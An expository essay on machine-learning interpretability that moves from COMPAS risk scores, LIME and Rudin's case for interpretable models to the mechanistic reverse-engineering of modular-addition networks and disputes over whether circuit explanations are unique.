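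Prediction is a much better test than asking people what they like, but researchers disagree about what it measures. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the before-and-after design to language models' explanations of their own answers, with both people and other language models as predictors. It accepts that simulatability can count as a special case of faithfulness. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* argues instead that such tests shift the focus from faithfulness to usefulness, and warns that a language model acting as the predictor can make its predictions without using the explanation.

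The second view seems more accurate, because a false explanation can lead to correct predictions. For example, someone might explain an opaque pneumonia model by claiming that it gives lower risk scores to patients who use inhalers. Doctors could then predict its low scores for most asthmatics, even if the model had no information about inhalers.

Such a test does not need a trained model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), the researchers simulated an AI and fixed its classification of each time-series plot in advance. Participants learned to predict these classifications from plots with heat maps marking the parts that supposedly decided the answer. The researchers varied how much the marked area overlapped with the part that really distinguished the two classes, from 100% down to 55%.

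## Recidivism scores and the choice to explain or replace

Courts, jails and parole boards in the United States use risk scores to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. One of the most widely used, COMPAS, comes from Northpointe, now called equivant, which keeps the calculation secret. Some researchers try to make such scores understandable by fitting a simpler model to their outputs, which is a form of post-hoc explanation, one of Lipton's two definitions of interpretability. Others want courts to replace the scores with models that anyone can read, which fits his other definition, transparency.

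### What a defendant could check

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending on all three scales, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the scores' accuracy because their formula was a trade secret.

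In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could dispute the scores and check 21 questions and answers in the report, such as the answer that police had arrested him 12 times. The court held that judges may consider COMPAS, but a score must not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. It also required reports to warn judges that the weighting is secret, that nobody has yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, and that some studies raise questions about its treatment of minorities.

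Loomis therefore had the inputs and the output but not the calculation between them. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He later found the error but could not get the decision changed because, without the calculation, he could not show that the error had affected his score.

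Part of the calculation is public. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the score for violent reoffending as

score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance

but does not disclose the weights. The last three inputs are subscales, which combine answers to a questionnaire. Critics often mention that the questionnaire covers 137 variables. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objects that most of these concern a person's needs and that the risk score has only six inputs. Both counts can be right, because one input may combine many answers. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, put the number of variables behind the violence score at up to 26.

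A person could work through a formula like this in a few minutes. COMPAS is opaque because the company withholds the weights, whereas a large neural network would remain opaque even if its owner published every weight. A court could make COMPAS transparent by ordering disclosure, but that has not happened. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026), a draft report for a New Mexico jail, still describes the weights as proprietary.

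### What outsiders inferred from the scores

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores it had obtained from Broward County, Florida, through a public-records request. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, against 23% of white defendants. This comparison does not require knowing how COMPAS works.

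ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* also describes a logistic regression fitted to the scores of 6,172 defendants. The regression uses race, sex, age, criminal record, type of charge and later reoffending to predict whether COMPAS gave a defendant a medium or high score. It predicts an 18% chance of such a score for a white man aged 25 to 45 who has no prior offences, faces a felony charge and does not reoffend. The chance for an otherwise identical black man is 26%, which is 45% higher.

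Someone who treats this regression as a stand-in for COMPAS will conclude that the score depends on race or something closely tied to it. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the charge of bias and called the regressions misspecified. Rudin, Wang and Coker also distrusted the regression and tested it by reconstructing one part of the score.

They looked for people whose current arrest was their first and who probably had the lowest possible value on every subscale, so only age should affect their scores. If the published formula is correct, those scores should fall on a straight line when plotted against age. Instead, the general score fell by about 0.056 points per year until age 33, by 0.032 per year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 per year after that.

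The researchers then subtracted this age term from the score and used criminal history to predict the remainder, first without race and then with it. Adding race reduced the typical error of their best method only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. The evidence for this is limited because they had none of the answers about work, education or drug use, and only the company could confirm the reconstruction. Northpointe's researchers later replied that the published formula was an informal description and that details of how the score transforms its variables were beyond the guide's scope. This reply suggests that the age term is indeed curved.

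ProPublica's published regression uses three age bands, although Rudin and colleagues fault it for assuming a linear effect of age. A similar objection still applies, because the regression doesn't distinguish between ages from 25 to 45, while the reconstructed age term lowers the score by about 0.74 points between 26 and 44. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger than white ones, so the regression may attribute some of the effect of age to race. A stand-in model can match the original's scores fairly well and still rely on a variable that the original doesn't use.

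### LIME, a stand-in for one case

ProPublica fitted one regression to thousands of people. LIME, one of the methods that Hase and Bansal tested, fits a separate stand-in to each case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model that a user can run. It has five steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of readable components, such as the words in a text or the patches of an image.
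2. Create variants of the case by removing components at random.
3. Run the opaque model on each variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original case.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few components to the weighted outputs.

The explanation ξ(x) of a case x is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, L measures how badly g imitates f near the case, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make the penalty infinite for any linear model with more than K components, so K is a strict limit. They define L as

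L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the variants. In each term, z is the variant in the opaque model's input format, z′ lists which components are present, and D(x, z) is the variant's distance from the case. The width σ controls how quickly a variant's influence fades with distance. Checking every set of K components would take too long, so LIME first chooses K components with the lasso, a type of regression that shrinks weak effects to zero. It then calculates their weights by least squares.

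Suppose an opaque model starts everyone at a 20% risk of reoffending. It adds 10 percentage points for more than three prior arrests and 5 for a missed court date. It adds another 30 if someone with more than three prior arrests is also under 25, but being under 25 adds nothing on its own. A defendant under 25 with more than three prior arrests and a missed court date therefore gets a risk of 65%.

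Three facts allow only eight variants, so there is no need to sample at random. Let σ be such that each removed fact halves the variant's weight:

| Under 25 | Over three arrests | Missed court date | Weight | Opaque model | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 65% | 60% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 35% | 40% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.5 | 25% | 30% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
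| No | No | Yes | 0.25 | 25% | 10% |
| No | Yes | No | 0.25 | 30% | 40% |
| Yes | No | No | 0.25 | 20% | 30% |
| No | No | No | 0.125 | 20% | 10% |

With a limit of two components, LIME drops the missed court date, which has the weakest effect, and fits

stand-in risk = 10% + 20% × under 25 + 30% × over three arrests

A judge would take this to mean that youth adds 20 points. In the opaque model, youth adds 30 points for this defendant and nothing for a person with fewer arrests, so 20 is wrong for everyone. The weight also depends on σ. It would be 15 if all eight variants counted equally and close to 30 if σ were very small. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

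Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear stand-in if the opaque model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the stand-in fits the variants and showing the user the result. This would help here, since the stand-in is 5 points too low even for the defendant whose score it is supposed to explain.

### Rudin's case for replacement

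Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people should not settle for explanations of this kind when a decision seriously affects someone's life. The argument has four premises:

1. If an explanation always matched the opaque model, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases.
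2. People cannot tell which cases those are, so they cannot fully trust the explanation or the model.
3. An inherently interpretable model does not have this problem, because its explanation is part of its own computation.
4. Many high-stakes decisions use tables of meaningful variables, and on such data an interpretable model can usually be as accurate as an opaque one.

Rudin concludes that people making these decisions should use interpretable models. One proposal is a law against deploying an opaque model when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A milder version would require companies to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task.

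Ribeiro and colleagues accept much of the first premise. They agree that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and they aim only for faithfulness near one case. But the premise depends on counting incomplete explanations as false. In the invented example, it is exactly true that the model would put the defendant's risk at 35% at age 40, although this leaves out nearly everything about the model. Anyone who can run the model can check this estimate. The premise is much stronger against stand-ins, which are supposed to imitate the model and can fail to do so.

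A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would change a model's output. Rudin doubts that such explanations are enough for a judge, who must combine the score with facts that are not in the database. COMPAS, for example, does not use the seriousness of the current charge. A judge can allow for this only by knowing that seriousness is left out and roughly how much the other facts count, and a counterfactual about age does not provide either piece of information.

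### Three rules and a certificate

Rudin's main example of a replacement comes from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. Their algorithm, CORELS, learned this list from the Broward County data:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
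- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

In cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a method on data held back from training, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. Both are modest improvements on predicting no arrest for everyone, which would be right about 55% of the time because about 45% of the people in ProPublica's two-year data reoffended.

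The list is simulatable in a few seconds, and it is decomposable because each rule has a plain meaning. A reader can also find its faults. For example, it predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old woman with three prior offences but not for a 20-year-old woman with the same record, although younger people generally reoffend more. Rudin and colleagues value the list because people can see what it does and criticise it, but they do not recommend it for use in court.

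Short rules also leave less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin notes that if each of 130 COMPAS inputs has a 1% chance of being wrong, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error. The exact share is 73%. At the same error rate, the share would be 23% for the 26 variables behind the violence score and 3% for the three facts in the rule list.

Transparency does not make a score fair. Rudin, Wang and Coker found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. They claim only that people can debate a model's fairness more easily when they can read the model.

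CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible lists to try one by one, so CORELS builds them one rule at a time and rejects large groups at once. It can do this because later rules cannot change the prediction for anyone an earlier rule already applies to, so all lists that start with the same rules share the errors those rules make.

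Suppose the best complete list found so far scores 0.36, and the first two rules of another list already misclassify 35% of the training cases. With λ at 0.01, every list that begins with those two rules must score at least 0.37. CORELS can therefore discard all of those lists without examining them. When it has examined or discarded every possible list, the best one found is provably optimal. Angelino and colleagues call this proof a certificate of optimality. For the Broward County data, the search took less than a minute.

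The certificate is a good example of algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense, because it guarantees something about the result of training. It is slightly weaker than his own example, a guarantee of a unique solution, because another list might do equally well. It also covers only lists built from candidate rules chosen beforehand, and only their performance on the training data, so a defendant cannot infer from it that the predictions will be right for new people.

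Northpointe's researchers objected that a search algorithm like this is neither simple nor interpretable. Rudin and colleagues answered that only the complexity of the resulting model matters. Lipton's scheme also distinguishes the algorithm from the model it produces, and the certificate does not make the three rules easier to read. The certificate is useful when the best short list predicts badly, because it shows that a better search would not have found a good one.

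### Replies to the argument

One obstacle to replacing black-box models is the expense of building interpretable ones. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, point out that industries such as insurance and lending usually lack the expertise to build custom interpretable models. They think these firms must choose between basic models such as decision trees, which they consider uncompetitive, and ready-made neural networks. Rudin admits that interpretable models need more expert time and harder computation, but thinks the extra work is worthwhile to avoid flawed decisions in high-stakes cases. Her argument is convincing for recidivism, where one publicly funded model could serve a whole state, but less so for a small company with no statisticians.

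Commercial interests are harder to overcome, because a company cannot easily charge for three rules that a judge could memorise. Rudin sees no solution except policy. Northpointe's researchers replied that every agency using their tools already has full access to the variables and the scoring process. The person being scored, who has the strongest reason to check the result, does not have this access.

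A short list of rules is not an option for images and text because a single pixel, for example, has no useful meaning. Rudin instead proposes a network that works like Hase and Bansal's Prototype method but compares parts of a photograph with stored parts of training images. It might identify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The network is about as accurate as the opaque networks it is based on. But the earlier layers, which determine what counts as similar, are still an ordinary neural network. Madsen and colleagues similarly object that only one component is readable in many supposedly interpretable networks.

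Some explanations are useful without describing how a model works. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-back examples. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. This was enough to discredit the classifier, although LIME had not shown how the classifier combined the words. Rudin similarly concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem with a neural network that had learned to recognise the word "portable" on hospital X-ray images.

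For the posts, the explanation raised a suspicion that researchers could confirm by counting words. Madsen and colleagues likewise suggest that post-hoc methods suit drug discovery, where laboratory experiments can test the resulting hypotheses. A defendant who receives a LIME explanation of a secret score has no comparable way to check it. Post-hoc explanation is therefore much easier to defend as a way to find faults in a model than as a way to justify a decision to the person it affects.

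### Is an interpretable model as accurate?

Rudin's evidence for the accuracy claim comes mainly from individual projects. In work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the researchers gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that asked for an opaque model with an explanation. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well, and an additive model from Rudin's group won a prize. These are real applications, but Rudin, who advocates interpretable models, selected them.

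Large benchmarks give more systematic but still limited evidence. The comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which Billa and colleagues cite against a general trade-off, concentrates on additive models like the one for pneumonia and leaves out other interpretable methods. Billa and colleagues' own study covers a much wider range, but all sixteen of its methods count as interpretable, so it can't show whether avoiding opaque models reduces accuracy.

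It does show that the choice between interpretable models matters more for predicting numbers than for predicting yes-or-no answers. On 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, explainable boosting machines (additive models) and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula) consistently did best. On 79 datasets with yes-or-no answers, there was no stable ranking. Recidivism is a yes-or-no question, so it is not surprising that three rules can compete with a more elaborate score. When the task is to predict a number, a very simple model is more likely to lose accuracy, and the better alternatives may be too long for a person to simulate.

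Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models. The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best available. Because data are finite, many different models may fit them almost equally well. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes some simple models, so an accurate interpretable model often exists even if it is hard to find. As evidence, Rudin mentions that very different methods, such as random forests and neural networks, often perform similarly on the same data.

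The doubtful step in Rudin's argument is from having many about equally accurate models to expecting a simple one among them. Many neural networks classify photographs about equally well, but nobody would expect a short rule list to match their accuracy. She presents the argument as a conjecture about what often happens, and a search such as CORELS can test it for a particular dataset and type of model.

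Equally accurate models can also make very different predictions. If two models are each right for 660 of 1,000 people, they could disagree about as many as 680, because they might be wrong about different people. Replacing COMPAS with the rule list could therefore change the predictions for many defendants. The list cannot explain a score that COMPAS has already given, so it would not have resolved Loomis's complaint.

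The existence of many good models supports replacing a model but weakens attempts to explain it with a stand-in. When several stand-ins fit about equally well, their fit cannot show which variables the original uses. Rudin, Wang and Coker mention an analysis by Fisher and colleagues, who searched all the models that closely imitate COMPAS for those that depend most and least on race.

### What EU law requires of an explanation

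Rudin complained that European data-protection law might require an explanation without requiring it to be accurate or faithful. The EU's highest court has since clarified the matter in case C-203/22, which arose after an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to Malta's data-protection authority, the IDPC.

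The Court of Justice of the European Union said in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the explanation of an automated credit decision must enable the customer to understand and challenge it. The judgment, quoted by datenschutz-notizen, entitles the customer to an intelligible account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. The company gives this account instead of disclosing the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A company that believes the information includes a trade secret must turn to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

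The words "actually applied" bring this requirement closer to transparency than to post-hoc explanation in general. Neither a plausible story nor a stand-in model that matched the credit scores using different variables would satisfy it. But the standard is lower than simulatability, because the customer does not have to be able to work through the calculation. The company can also write its account after the decision, as long as the account is faithful. Loomis could check his answers and his score, while the Austrian customer is also entitled to know, at least in outline, how the company got from the customer's data to the score.

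## A modular-addition network reverse-engineered after training

Unlike COMPAS, a neural network can stay opaque even when its weights are public, but researchers can sometimes work out what those weights do. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the weights of a small trained network to work out how it does modular addition. Their work is hard to place in Lipton's division because they examined a finished model, as post-hoc methods do, but wanted to know how it works, which is the aim of transparency.

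### The network and its task

Addition modulo P means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by P. Clocks work modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues used P = 113. Their network receives two numbers from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. The answer with the highest score is its prediction.

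The network is a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind language models. It processes a pair of numbers, a and b, in three stages:

1. The embedding replaces each number with a list of 128 values set in training.
2. Attention combines the lists for a and b, in proportions that depend on a and b themselves.
3. A layer of 512 units takes weighted sums of the result and turns negative totals into zero. A last set of weights converts the units' activations into the 113 scores.

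Nanda and colleagues trained a network with over 220,000 weights to do modular addition. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs, with weight decay, a penalty that steadily pulls weights towards zero. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

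### Addition on a circle

The recovered algorithm places the numbers around a circle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/P. The embedding represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point at angle wa. Adding P to a number turns its point through k full circles, so numbers with the same remainder when divided by P share the same point.

Attention and the 512 units then combine the two points, using the identities

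cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last set of weights compares the result with each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score for a candidate remainder c is a weighted sum of terms, one for each frequency. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

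The method is easy to follow with P = 7. If k is 1, w is a seventh of a full turn, or about 51.4°. The number 3 becomes the point (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97). For 3 + 5, the identities give

cos(8w) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62

sin(8w) = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78

The point (0.62, 0.78) is also the point for 1, because 8w is one full turn plus w. The candidates then score as follows, with equal weight on two frequencies:

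| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Either frequency alone puts the right answer ahead by only 0.38, but together they put it ahead by 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more when P is large. In the 113-number network, the term for k = 14 gives 0.998 to an answer that is wrong by 8, almost as much as it gives the right answer, but the term for k = 35 gives that same wrong answer −0.990.

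### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm with Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies. Of 56 possible frequencies, the embedding contained significant amounts of only six, and the rest of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from the 512 units to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the size of the whole.

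The units' activations also fitted the algorithm. Each of the ten patterns draws on its own weighted combination of these activations, which should equal a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) if the algorithm is right. These formulas accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the combinations. For 433 of the 512 units, a formula built from sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the unit's activation.

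Such matches could still be a by-product of some other computation, so the researchers altered the network and measured its loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Formulas in place of the 433 units | 0.00000025 |
| Activations reduced to the ten patterns | 0.00000012 |
| All waves in the scores removed except those at the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
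| The ten patterns removed from the activations | 5.27 |

The last row shows that the network depends on the ten patterns, and the other rows show that it needs little else. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, gave similar results, each using three or four frequencies.

Two of the changes improved the network, which is good evidence that the algorithm is sufficient for the task. But the network evidently also computes something else that makes its answers very slightly worse. The description leaves this out, so strictly speaking it is a little unfaithful to the network.

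Other parts of the account were approximate too. The sum of cosines explains 95% of the variation in the scores. The remaining 79 units did not fit a single-frequency formula as well. Nanda and colleagues also ignored a connection that bypasses the units, since deleting it left accuracy unchanged. The deletion did nearly quadruple the loss, which had been tiny.

### The layer that remained a black box

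There was a larger gap in the middle of the network. As Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, pointed out, the earlier analysis described what goes into the layer of units and what comes out, but not how the units turn one into the other. They explained this step in a simpler variant of the network, whose attention always mixes a and b in equal proportions. It can therefore only average the two points on the circle. Because

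cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

and the same holds for sines with sin(w(a + b)/2) at the end, the average contains the angle w(a + b)/2, half of what the algorithm needs. The units have to double it.

Yip and colleagues found that each unit has its own offset, φ. The unit's activation follows cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), with negative values set to zero, and it adds to the score of c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the units approximates an integral:

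∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. Each unit supplies one thin rectangle under a curve, and the total area is the term that the algorithm requires. In the network they studied most closely, the sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5% on average, depending on the frequency.

Yip and colleagues also proved limits on this error from the weights, without running every input, but these limits were much looser, at 48% to 70%. They attribute the difference to an incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors cancel out.

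Their standard of proof comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), in which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used the length of a proof to measure understanding. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Someone who knows nothing about how a network works can establish its accuracy only by running all 16.8 million inputs, while someone who understands it can cover many inputs with one argument.

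| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because the weights contain irregularities that the explanation does not cover. These do little harm in practice, but a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. An ablation is a milder test because it usually sets the unexplained parts to zero or their average, so an explanation can pass the ablations and still support only a weak guarantee.

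### The network and its description

A person would need over half a million multiplications and additions to work through Nanda and colleagues' network for one pair of numbers, which would take about a month at five seconds each. The recovered algorithm needs about 2,200, or three hours, mostly for scoring 113 candidate answers. The network itself is therefore still not simulatable in Lipton's sense. The algorithm is much closer, and anyone with a calculator can carry it out when P = 7 and there are two frequencies.

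Simulatability in the newer sense, the ability to predict a model's outputs, does not show whether someone understands how this network works. Anyone who knows that the network adds modulo 113 can predict its answers perfectly without knowing that it computes them using rotations around a circle.

The network still performs well when formulas replace most of its units, so someone might object that the description could replace the network entirely. Rudin argued that any model becomes unnecessary once it is perfectly explained, and nobody needs a neural network to add. The objection would matter more for a network that had learned a procedure people did not already know.

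The analysis did more for decomposability. Nobody could interpret the 128 values that represent the number 37 until the analysis let researchers read them as positions on a few circles. The network had not changed, so whether a model is decomposable depends partly on what people have learned about it. This network still falls short of Lipton's full standard, but far more of its parts now have an intuitive explanation.

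Nanda and colleagues call their method post-hoc. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use the word for any method that requires no retraining. Both uses refer only to timing. Unlike many post-hoc explanations in Lipton's sense, the one from Nanda and colleagues largely shows how the model works. Researchers disagree about how to classify such work, but the case for transparency is fairly strong here because Nanda and colleagues read the network's own weights, whereas studies of large language models often read a stand-in for the model.

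### What the analysis revealed about training

The analysis also bears on algorithmic transparency. Nanda and colleagues learned a good deal about the training procedure by applying their ablations to copies of the network saved during training. They measured how well each copy performed with only the five frequencies the final network uses, and how well it performed on the training pairs without them.

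Up to about pass 1,400, removing the five frequencies did no harm, because the network was memorising the training pairs. From then until about pass 9,400, removing them did more and more harm as the circuit formed alongside the memorised answers, but performance on new pairs had not yet improved. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, which needed larger weights, and performance on new pairs jumped only at this stage. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty did not grok.

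This explains a puzzling jump during training, but only in retrospect. The researchers had to know the final frequencies before they could look for them in copies of the network saved earlier in training, and they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues later treated grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, predicted two further kinds of behaviour from this account, and then confirmed them.

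Training also has no unique solution. One of the extra networks used frequencies 40, 44 and 53, and another used 17, 32, 42 and 51. Multiplying every number by 2 modulo 113 keeps all the sums correct but changes each frequency into another. As with the weights on the two glucose machines, the task doesn't determine the choice, so it must depend on the random starting weights and the particular training pairs.

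### Clock and Pizza

Different frequencies still leave the algorithm the same. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that the algorithm can vary as well. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and called the procedure described above the Clock. When they fixed the attention proportions, as in the variant that Yip and colleagues later studied, the networks learned a different procedure, which they called the Pizza. It averages the two points on the circle and determines which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. Its scores follow

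|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is a weakness. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, with k = 1, it equals 0.62, so every score shrinks by the same proportion and the right answer still scores highest. For 0 + 3 it is only 0.22, because 0 and 3 lie almost opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. Networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of pairs right, compared with 91.4% for three circles.

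In the one-circle versions of this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Networks trained with settings between fixed and ordinary attention switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention became more flexible, and wider networks switched at more flexible settings. All the networks had the same task and reached perfect accuracy on the test pairs.

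Many networks used neither procedure. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in clean circles. Zhong and colleagues left the others for future study. Their criterion for a circle was strict, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) treats circular arrangements as a robust regularity, citing seven studies, including theirs. Even so, an engineer who knew the data and the training method could not have confidently predicted which algorithm a new network would learn.

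McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and Pizza procedures are both versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In a network, the units at each frequency narrow the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and the groups for several frequencies have only the right answer in common. The researchers predicted that the number of frequencies would grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments with a wide range of moduli agreed with this.

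In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the Clock, as originally described, does not arise naturally. They compared 703 trained networks and also downloaded Zhong and colleagues' Clock network, where the totals entering the units formed the same disc as in a Pizza network. If they are right, Nanda and colleagues' account of where the network multiplies sines and cosines needs correcting, but the formula for the scores can stand.

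The scores alone are not enough to tell whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza method. Yip and colleagues found that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the complete scores of their Pizza network, while the Pizza formula explained 86%. Weaker waves at twice each main frequency strengthen the right answer when the two points are nearly opposite, which hides the Pizza pattern.

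Whether similar networks learn one algorithm or several therefore depends on how detailed the description is. An engineer can use the unifying theory to predict roughly what kind of solution a network will learn, which is some progress towards algorithmic transparency. But the theory is based on experiments and on theorems that assume a particular form for the units. It does not prove that training must reach such a solution, and it does not predict which frequencies a given network will use.

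### Several explanations of one network

The dispute over the Clock network raises the possibility that two incompatible explanations of the same weights could both pass the usual tests. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues showed that this happens even in very small networks.

Suppose a network answers yes when exactly one of two switches is on. One part checks that at least one switch is on, but not both. Another part checks whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. A final unit answers yes if either part does. A researcher can delete either part without changing any answer, so each part alone passes as the circuit behind the behaviour. Two researchers could therefore report different circuits and different algorithms with equally good evidence.

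In this case they could report both parts, but the result from Méloux and colleagues is harder to avoid. They trained small networks on toy tasks, where they could list every candidate explanation. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), they found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that a single circuit allowed several interpretations. Stricter tests change a value inside the network and check that the proposed algorithm responds in the same way. Several algorithms could still pass these tests for the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

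One possible reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what a model will do and helps people change it. This standard is reasonable for an engineer who wants to fix a fault, but if two incompatible explanations meet it, meeting it does not establish how the model works. Accepting it therefore removes much of what distinguished reverse engineering from post-hoc explanation.

Sun and Toneva respond by asking an easier question, whether two networks share an interpretation, whatever it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, and estimate this by comparing the networks' activations. To test the method, they wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, and built 100 networks for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, different procedures based on sorting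 had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another but only 0.01 to those based on counting. The method can show that two networks probably work alike, so researchers might not need to analyse both. It does not show which of two rival accounts of a single network is correct.

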